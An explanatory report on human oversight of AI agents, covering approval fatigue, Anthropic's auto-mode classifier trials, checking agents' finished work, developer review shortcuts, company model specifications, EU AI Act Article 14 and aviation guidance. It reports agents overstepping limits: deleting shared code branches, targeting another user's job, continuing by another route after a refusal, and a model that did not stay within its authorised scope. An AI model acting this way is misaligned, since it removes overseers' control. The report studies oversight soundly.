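| Afterwards | Check the tickets and try to cancel wrong ones | The mistake looks plausible, or the tickets are non-refundable |

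In practice, people are most involved in the planning. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. These percentages are rough because an AI model attributed the decisions. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A decision about how to do something can be the dangerous one, as when an agent deletes a folder to get rid of an error message.

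### Fourteen principles for agents

Microsoft's eighteen guidelines date from 2019, when most AI features did one small thing at a time, such as suggesting the next word. In *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a set for agents. In April 2026 they searched a large database of computing research for papers published since 2019 on designing agents or on how people interact with them. They found 216 records and kept 106 after excluding papers for reasons such as involving no human users or having no evidence for their claims.

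Four researchers coded these papers, and one of them grouped the findings into 15 themes, which became candidate principles. Three team members then applied the candidates to current products. They dropped one principle because it concerned the design process rather than the agent's behaviour.

| Stage | Principle | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Initially | 1. Set accurate expectations | Tell users beforehand what the agent can and can't do |
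| | 2. Calibrate anthropomorphism | Make it only as human-like as the task requires |
| | 3. Establish clear relational framing | Make clear whether it is, say, an assistant or a companion |
| During interaction | 4. Negotiate shared control | Shift control with the task and the risk, and let users override the agent at any point |
| | 5. Make intent transparent | Show what it is doing and why, in as much detail as this user needs |
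| | 6. Use appropriate social cues | Make it pleasant to work with, without inviting too much trust |
| | 7. Manage proactive initiative | Keep non-urgent interruptions to a minimum |
| Over time | 8. Adapt to user state | Go by what users do now, not only by what they said at the start |
| | 9. Capture goals and values in memory | Remember what users want as well as what they did |
| | 10. Prevent unhealthy dependency | Avoid flattery, overclaiming and anything else that makes users needlessly dependent |
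| | 11. Maintain behavioural consistency | Be predictable, even at some cost in accuracy |
| When things go wrong | 12. Support shared repair | Let the user and the agent both help to sort out a misunderstanding |
| | 13. Tailor recovery to failure type | Work hardest to avoid the costliest errors |
| | 14. Combine cognitive and affective repair | Explain what went wrong and acknowledge the mistake |

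Some of these guidelines rest on very little evidence. The twelfth comes mainly from one study of which repair method people preferred when a chatbot misunderstood them. The eleventh draws on experiments with a real-time game, in which people coped better with systematic errors than with random ones. That makes sense when errors are frequent and do little harm, because players can learn the pattern. Learning from repeated errors is less acceptable when each one is serious, such as when an agent buys non-refundable flights for the wrong week.

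Zhu and colleagues also used the principles to inspect nine agents, spending about an hour and a half on each. They scored each principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at 1.14, and the companionship app Character.ai had the lowest, at −0.36. Preventing unhealthy dependency was the lowest-scoring principle across the nine agents, at −1.22. They could judge the thirteenth principle in only four agents, because it is hard to see how an agent recovers from a failure without staging one.

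The principles rest on earlier research and the judgment of the people who wrote them. Nobody compared users of an agent that follows the principles with users of one that doesn't, and Zhu and colleagues call the inspection an early demonstration. They anticipate the objection that much of the research predates agents built on language models, and reply that the principles describe a relationship rather than a technology. This is convincing for principles such as telling users what the agent can't do. It is less convincing for shared control, because the older agents were often scripted and didn't ask for permission so frequently. The fourth principle gives users the power to intervene but doesn't specify how often the agent should ask.

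### Requests that people stop reading

Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were accepting 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

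If 99% of an agent's commands are harmless, a careful reader should approve 99% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether they are paying attention, somebody has to show them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous command. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic also ran the same commands past auto mode, software that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The table is calculated from Anthropic's counts.

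| | Software blocked the command | Software allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The software alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. Letting testers block commands as well would have raised that to only 89.6%, because they caught few of the ones the software missed.

This result should be treated with caution because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving, and because Anthropic was making the case for a change to its own product. The account also omits how many harmless commands the testers refused or the software blocked in this experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the software blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review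 high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the experiment, since someone reviewing one important change may do much better than someone dismissing the sixtieth pop-up of the day.

Poorly worded requests also make it harder for users to catch mistakes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative. One request was to run a script with a routine name, and the screen didn't show the script's contents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. A user who doesn't know that "reset --hard" discards unsaved work can't judge a request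 to run a command that ends with it.

These problems also occur outside AI. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research from 2010 and 2012 in which few people read or understood their phones' permission screens, and people accepted consent notices that looked like ones they had seen before. Agents make the problem worse by asking for permission more often.

Many people respond by turning off permission requests. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point told it to skip permission checks or to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and concluded that the agents often make users choose between too many requests and an automatic reviewer they can barely control.

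Users can turn off approval requests and still supervise the agent. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reposts the findings of a February 2026 Anthropic study, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to 9% of turns according to *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an unofficial summary of the study. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

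Experienced users may well see it that way, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action. The Decoder also reports that people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in simple tasks but only 67% in complex ones, so they supervised the agent less where it was probably more likely to make mistakes.

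A long run of approvals is poor evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from this history would ask even less often, based on decisions nobody had really made. Refusals can also fail to stop an agent. One participant turned down several requests, but the agent carried on in another way, and the participant was unsure whether it was still keeping to the limit they had tried to set.

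### Checking the finished work

People who don't watch each step an agent takes have to catch its errors at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people do this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

In the initial study, participants had Magentic-UI do three jobs at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list a website's tuna appetisers, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The finished work was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza, 5 of 10 at the appetisers and 10 of 12 at the aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

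Participants had a full record of what the agent had done, with screenshots, but they found it long and repetitive. The researchers then made three kinds of summary by hand to try out instead. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with links to the evidence, and the third listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. In the aquarium task, for example, an assumption might be that the family doesn't live in Washington state, whose residents pay less.

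Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text, and 65% with the requirements and assumptions. This ranking is tentative because each summary was used with different tasks and each percentage is based on only 23 judgments. In their comments, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps to explain the ranking. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website and looked up the price without showing that it read the wrong price.

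The last study tested a new display that showed the requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant part of the record. It marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Twelve new participants judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

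| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they missed one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, which the researchers don't consider a meaningful gain. The counts are more worrying, because people caught exactly as many errors as before. The whole gain came from two correct answers that they no longer rejected. In the earlier arithmetic, *k* rose slightly and *r* stayed at 54%.

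People who miss an error but feel unsure may look again before they pay for the tickets or send the report. With the new display, average confidence in these mistaken judgments rose from just below the middle of the scale to above it, so fewer people would probably look again. Faster checking could add to the harm, because someone who saves 40 seconds a task may hand the agent more tasks. If they still miss nearly half of its errors, more errors will get through in total.

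The ticks may be part of the reason, because they were based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, and a clearer layout couldn't expose the error. The nurse with the bleeding patient would have had the same problem with a confidence score.

These effects are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the effect on confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a benefit of the new display. Still, participants liked the requirements and relied on them heavily, so a company that asked only for their opinions would probably have considered the redesign a success.

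### The shortcuts developers take

People who use agents all day have less time per task than the participants had. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers described working with the agent at four of the moments in the museum example: setting limits beforehand, planning, watching it work and reviewing the result. They put a lot of effort into planning, and some wrote the key piece of code themselves to show the agent what they wanted. They rarely watched it work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers had split their projects into small tasks that the agent finished quickly, so the finding may not hold for an agent that runs for hours.

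Reviewing was the hardest part. Agents produce a lot of code, and people find code harder to understand when they didn't write it. When the agent fixes one problem it may change something else, so the developer has to read everything again. Most of the developers had found ways around this:

- Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
- Some treated code as correct if it passed its tests. One argued that with good enough tests, nobody would need to read the code at all.
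- Some skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- When they didn't know the subject, some just trusted the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody could read everything. Some are riskier than others. Tests run the code, so they give the developer evidence independent of the agent's account, unless the agent also wrote the tests. A plan doesn't show what the agent did afterwards. Trusting the agent on an unfamiliar subject is the riskiest, because the person has no way to notice a mistake. Interviews can't show how many errors each shortcut lets through, but an employer could find out by planting known errors in finished work.

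### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these problems are self-reinforcing because "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, supervising an agent requires close attention, an up-to-date picture of what it is doing and enough skill to judge its work. Current agents produce more material than anyone can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, so people start to approve by reflex. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it.

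The argument extends Bainbridge's ironies of automation by adding a step that process plants in 1983 didn't have. Companies can use people's approvals to train and evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write smooth, confident summaries, even if nobody intends it, and those summaries are even easier to approve without thinking.

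Some parts of the argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that people refuse fewer dangerous commands as a session goes on. The claim that skill declines over months relies mainly on studies of other kinds of work, such as essay writing, and the colonoscopy study showed how hard it is to separate lost skill from everything else that changes. The training loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened. Samir Passi worked on both the paper and the interviews with developers that it cites several times, so the two aren't fully independent.

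Mitchell and colleagues largely support asking people for approval less often and at better-chosen moments. They describe an expert's attention as scarce, and suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it as a whole. They doubt that better tools are enough without workplace changes such as breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and an end to targets that reward quick approval.

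Some evidence supports having agents ask for approval less often. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, against 3% of its requests to run something, so they evidently engage more with plans. But they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that requests fell by 84% when Claude Code could act freely inside a closed-off area of the computer. According to the unofficial summary of the February study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask eight times in a thousand actions.

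How much this would help depends on whether people use the attention they save to check the remaining requests more carefully. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. A person who is asked to approve every action and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, like the testers late in a session, will stop an average of 0.5. If software instead asks only about the 30 riskiest actions, and these include nine of the ten dangerous ones, the tenth will go ahead without anybody being asked. A person who catches half of the nine will stop an average of 4.5, but one who catches 17%, like the testers early in a session, will stop only about 1.5.

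Asking less often is only part of the solution, since even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands. The requests also have to be worth reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that each one show whether the person can undo the action, with a stronger warning if they can't. For the museum tickets, the request could be "Pay £60 for four tickets on Saturday 14 March, non-refundable?" instead of "Allow this action?", so that the family has details to check. People might also check more carefully if a third of the requests were dangerous instead of one in a hundred, but none of the experiments described here tested that.

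Employers could measure whether people are still reading the requests by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous one, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this but note that it is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge staff.

Anthropic has moved towards asking users for approval less often. It made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. In auto mode, the software blocks risky actions and lets the agent look for another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the person. By then the person may know little about what the agent has been doing, a problem that pilots and drivers also face when automation hands control back to them.

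### What companies ask of the agent itself

These checks matter less if the agent stops when it should. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says an agent should act within a scope agreed with the people it works for. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, what side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. The agent should also avoid unintended side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.

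Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's judgment about when to ask. It notes that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so the model should look for ways to keep working, such as making choices that people can reverse. It also says that pausing is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action. If another AI agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, the model should treat this as a report that somebody approved, and check it if the action is consequential.

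In many cases the two documents would lead to the same behaviour. Suppose the family let the agent spend £60, but the only tickets left are non-refundable and cost £75. Under the Model Spec, the purchase is outside the agreed scope, so the agent has to ask. Under the constitution, it could put the tickets in the basket, look for alternatives and ask before paying. The documents differ more when nobody has set a limit. OpenAI's approach relies more on agreeing the scope beforehand, which people often can't do fully, while Anthropic's relies more on the model recognising a risky moment.

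Anthropic's record of its own agents' mistakes shows why that is difficult. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old versions of some code), and the agent deleted the copies on a shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode also misjudges consent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the software correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

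An instruction to ask when unsure would not have helped if the agents were confident. Microsoft's guideline to do less when in doubt has the same weakness. A rule about irreversible actions is more robust because it applies however confident the agent is. The agent should ask before deleting the shared copies even if it is certain the user wants them gone.

Publishing such a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

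## Human oversight as a legal duty and as a job

Somebody has to be able to stop an AI system that may not stop when it should. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes *human oversight* a legal duty for the systems it classes as high-risk. Human oversight means that a person deliberately monitors an AI system and can correct or stop it. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone programs for tasks such as sorting applicants or marking exams. Others are part of a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a lift or a medical device.

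### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. Its first three paragraphs set general requirements. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

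The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples below are set in a hypothetical university that uses AI to mark exams.

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | In exam marking |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong | Know that it tends to mark down correct but unusual answers |
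| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Remember that a plausible mark can be wrong |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Know whether "70%" is the student's mark or the AI's confidence |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | Change a mark, or mark a paper by hand |
| (e) | Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | Stop the marks from going out |

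Clause (b) requires only awareness of over-reliance, not a design that reduces it, such as one where people answer before they see the AI's answer. Clause (e) sensibly adds the words "in a safe state", since stopping can be dangerous, as when a partly automated car switches off and leaves nobody driving.

The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Article 14 doesn't specify how many people must check anything else.

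### Who has to do what, and from when

The law divides responsibility for oversight between the *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system.

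This division is sensible, since a software company can't choose a university's staff. But the provider knows most about how the system fails, while the deployer knows how much time the overseer will have. A provider could recommend that someone review every low mark, and the university could give that person only 20 minutes to get through them all. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the problem might appear only once the work has begun.

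None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The law firm Cooley says the amendment took effect on 27 July. According to the EEAS's *Council gives final green light to simplify and streamline rules*, the duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The Commission's text shows no change to Article 14.

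The Commission had proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were late. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them at its request and were due to finish by April 2025. A company that follows a standard the EU has formally accepted can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. One draft covers human oversight, logging and transparency. Until the EU accepts such a standard, companies have to work from the law and from guidance such as the guideline on Article 14 by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

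### How European aviation approaches the same problem

Aircraft come under separate aviation law, so Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly. But the AI Act requires the Commission to take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when making aviation rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing guidance on AI since before the Act. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, starts by classifying a system according to how much authority the person keeps.

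| Level | What the system does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the person perceive or analyse a situation | Full |
| 1B | Helps the person choose what to do | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks as the person directs | Full |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and makes decisions that the person supervises | Partial |
| 3A | Acts by itself, and alerts the person if necessary | Limited |
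| 3B | Acts without supervision | None |

These levels are unrelated to those for cars, where Level 2 means partial driving automation. A planner that recommends a route around a storm would probably be Level 1B on this scale. The paper's detailed objectives cover Levels 1 and 2.

EASA's human-factors objectives are more specific than Article 14, especially for 2B. The system should help the pilot keep an up-to-date picture of the situation, and should ask for a cross-check when procedures require the pilot to validate a decision. In an abnormal situation, it should share its diagnosis, its proposed solution and the likely consequences. It should also allow changes to who does which task during the flight. EASA pairs many objectives with "anticipated means of compliance", which outline what a company seeking approval could do to satisfy the agency.

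Aviation also has an older rule on cockpit design, the European certification specification CS 25.1302. It requires the equipment in a large aeroplane to let a trained crew do their tasks safely and, as far as practicable, manage their own errors. To help show that a design complies, applicants can describe it, compare it with an approved one or analyse it, but the guidance also provides for evaluations and tests with pilots in simulators or in flight. How much these tests reveal depends on their scenarios. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, under the American system, left out the sensor failure that could activate MCAS.

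The concept paper isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA published a formal proposal on AI trustworthiness, NPA 2025-07, which turns much of the same approach into draft specifications. EASA took comments on it until February 2026. Because the proposal is more recent, it is a better guide to what applicants will face, but it isn't binding either unless EASA adopts it.

### Oversight without proof that it works

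Critics object that laws like the AI Act rely on human oversight without requiring evidence that it reduces harm. Ben Green made this argument in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 policies. In his view, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift the blame for the algorithms' errors. He would require government agencies to show evidence for their form of oversight before they adopt an algorithm.

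The criticism applies less clearly to Article 14, which requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". A regulator could rely on that word against a company whose overseers catch nothing. But the article doesn't define how effective oversight has to be, or require anyone to measure it. The Act requires providers to declare how accurate their system is, but not how accurate people are when they use it (*k* and *r* in the earlier arithmetic).

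The usual reply is that a general law can't contain the tests. The same article covers exam marking, recruitment and border control, and no single required catch rate would suit all of them. Technical standards can be more specific, and experts can revise them as research improves. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier (2025) propose that the standards refer to the state of research on over-reliance and hold both providers and deployers to account for it.

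This reply seems right about where the details belong, but it does less to justify having no general duty to produce evidence. A law can require evidence and leave the method to standards, roughly as the aviation rule does. The reply also depends on the standards being demanding. If a standard were just a checklist, a company could comply by documenting a stop button, a training course and a named overseer, without anyone finding out whether the overseer notices errors.

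### What researchers have proposed instead

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and experiments with people, which cost much more and have to fit the setting. Joint Activity Testing is one of the experimental methods.

Another approach is to list what an overseer needs and check for each one. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions: the overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise a problem, be in control of their own attention and conduct, and intend to do the job properly. Article 14 mostly addresses the first two.

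Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer the most complete framework so far. It came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and its 20 authors include psychologists, computer scientists and a legal scholar. They define oversight partly by its results, so that its effectiveness is the reduction in the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

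- *Handover.* The person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits.
- *Error detection.* The person identifies bad output and decides whether to override it.
- *Synergy.* The person corrects the AI's errors and also leaves its correct answers alone.

The framework also separates oversight into layers. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for bleeding in brain scans, and the AI begins to miss small bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. She may see only one or two such errors and take them for isolated mistakes. In the *systemic* layer, a developer who examines results from thousands of scans can spot the pattern and retrain the model. In the *compliance* layer, an official can enforce the hospital's legal and contractual obligations. Article 14 focuses on people who oversee the system in use, but some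 errors can be seen only in data combined from many cases.

For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. They then ask whether the overseer is able to intervene and whether an intervention is feasible. An organisation records its answers in a template covering the task, the AI, the people and the procedures.

The researchers filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case exposed a flaw, because two people were formally responsible for oversight and each could have assumed that the other was dealing with a problem. In a conventional list of safeguards, the second person might have counted as an advantage.

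The template documents a plan for oversight but doesn't measure whether the plan works. A hospital could fill in every box and still have a radiologist who accepts every wrong answer from the AI. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing is still an open problem, and warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they can't prevent.

### Eighty-two exam answers in twenty minutes

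Two of Sterz's conditions, attention and intention, depend on what the job of oversight is like. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had 12 people try the job briefly. Six were computer science students and six were psychology researchers, and all had marked work before. Working in groups of three, they had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer.

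Most of them started to re-mark every answer and compare their mark with the AI's. They soon found this impossible, and many felt frustrated, bored or useless. One said the layout had made them fall back into old marking habits. When they discussed better approaches, they proposed checking only some answers, but disagreed about which. One student looked for undeserved points because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from people. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, and found that more satisfying. Some preferred the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

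These preferences affect safety because they determine which errors overseers look for. If every overseer prefers to rescue failing students, nobody will catch the AI giving full marks for a wrong answer. In medical or engineering exams, that mistake could be more dangerous than wrongly failing a student.

In a second session, the groups designed interfaces on paper. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark, so that overseers wouldn't feel they had to mark everything. Every design included ways to sort or group the answers. One group wanted a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange answers with colleagues, and others wanted the AI to appear as a character they could talk to. The researchers warn that such a character could increase bias.

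Faas and colleagues combined the results with SMART, a model from job design research. Under this model, good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and some autonomy, connects them with others, and makes tolerable demands. They arrived at twelve considerations for designers, such as showing overseers the effect of their interventions. These considerations come from 12 people's opinions and a theory about jobs in general, and the workshops didn't test whether the paper designs would help anyone find errors.

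### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) later tried some of these ideas on a real job. For *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students practised exercises with an AI assistant. Each tutor had to review at least five of the anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. The researchers attended the tutors' weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

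After six weeks the tutors described the work as boring and repetitive. They had plenty of freedom and a manageable workload, but they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The comments mostly had no effect, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before letting them affect students. The researchers used them to revise the assistant only once, in week nine, when they also introduced five new features that the tutors used for about three weeks.

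| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let them choose conversations, for example by length | Among the most valued; made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let them post a conversation for other tutors to discuss | Among the most valued; created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own reviews | Useful, but they wanted it more often |
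| Revised assistant | Shortened its explanations and made its hints less revealing, as tutors had asked | Showed that their work could matter, but they wanted continual changes |
| Save for later | Let them return to a conversation | Little discussed; one tutor used it to get advice from others |
| Student messages | Let them write to the student | Some corrections became more direct, but students couldn't reply |

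In the questionnaires, seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the eighth reported no change. Although tutors praised the sharing feature, all but one rated their sense of connection with others as unchanged or lower. The researchers suggest that the feature made tutors notice the connection that was missing. There were only eight tutors and no comparison group, so the effect of the new interface on these ratings can't be separated from the effects of growing experience or the approaching end of term.

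The tutors disagreed about how the assistant should behave, a problem no interface could fix. Some of their comments contradicted each other, and one tutor saw a fault in one conversation and the opposite fault in the next. Faas and colleagues argue that someone in charge has to set the standard, since otherwise it is left to whichever tutor is reading. Testing oversight also requires a standard, because nobody can count the errors a tutor misses without first deciding what counts as an error.

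The study measured how the work felt to the tutors, not how well they did it. The popular filter might even have made oversight worse, because it let tutors concentrate on the conversations they found most stimulating. A student may also get bad advice in a long, dull conversation, and if all eight tutors avoid those, none of them will see the errors.

### Trading accuracy for enjoyment

Employers could also decide that people should keep some of the work they enjoy, even where AI does it better. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on how much accuracy people would give up for a worker's enjoyment. In the first, 200 participants played a manager who assigned projects to an AI or a human worker. For each project, they saw how accurate the AI and the worker would be, and how much the worker would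 enjoy it compared with their other work.

The choices fitted a simple formula:

score = constant + 0.09 × (person's accuracy − AI's accuracy) + 0.03 × person's enjoyment

Participants were more likely to choose the person when the score was higher. Dividing the accuracy weight by the enjoyment weight shows that it takes 3.46 points of enjoyment, before rounding, to make up for one point of accuracy. If the person was 10 points less accurate than the AI, about 35 extra points of enjoyment would cancel out the difference. Participants gave more weight to sparing someone an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one.

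The second experiment, with 600 new participants, added the stakes of each project.

| Stakes | Enjoyment needed to offset 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Low | 30 points |
| Medium | 40 points |
| High | 61 points |

The researchers gave the same decisions to 21 language models. Most models varied much more with the stakes than people did. Seventeen gave enjoyment more weight than people did when stakes were low, and 19 gave it less weight than people did when stakes were high. For five models, enjoyment never outweighed accuracy in the high-stakes projects.

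Participants made quick choices about imaginary workers, so the results don't predict what a real manager would do. The experiments also didn't involve overseers, but the pattern is relevant to them because the law requires oversight where the stakes are high, which is where the choices of both people and models depended least on whether the work was bearable.

### How a dull or powerless job could weaken the safeguard

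In these experiments, a worker's accuracy was fixed, regardless of how much they enjoyed the work. That is a reasonable simplification for one project, but risky for months of checking. Suppose an AI produces 50 wrong answers in every 1,000, and a new overseer catches 40 of them. If boredom halves the number caught over a year, 30 errors will get through, while the manager may still expect 10.

The main risk of dull work is that people stop paying attention. Bainbridge's point that people struggle to keep watching a display where little happens applies when an AI is rarely wrong. Reading old conversations is more eventful but also more repetitive, and one tutor eventually did not want to read any more. Approval fatigue among users of coding agents may be the same decline in attention, happening faster.

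Powerless overseers may lose the intention to do the job well. An overseer who reports the same fault every week and sees no change has little reason to report it again. This affects more than that person's own cases, because developers in the systemic layer rely partly on such reports to find out what is going wrong. Overseers also have reason to stay quiet if they expect blame for overriding the AI but none for agreeing with it.

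The argument is plausible, but there is little evidence for its last step, that a better job leads to better oversight. Neither study by Faas and colleagues measured errors. The experiments with meal planners and with displays for checking agents' work showed that what people like can differ from what helps them catch errors, so an employer can't rely on overseers' satisfaction alone to judge how well they catch errors.

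Responding to overseers' reports is probably the safest improvement, since it doesn't require less careful checking and the tutors wanted it throughout. Under Article 26, a deployer must report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, but it has no duty to tell the overseer who noticed the problem what happened next.
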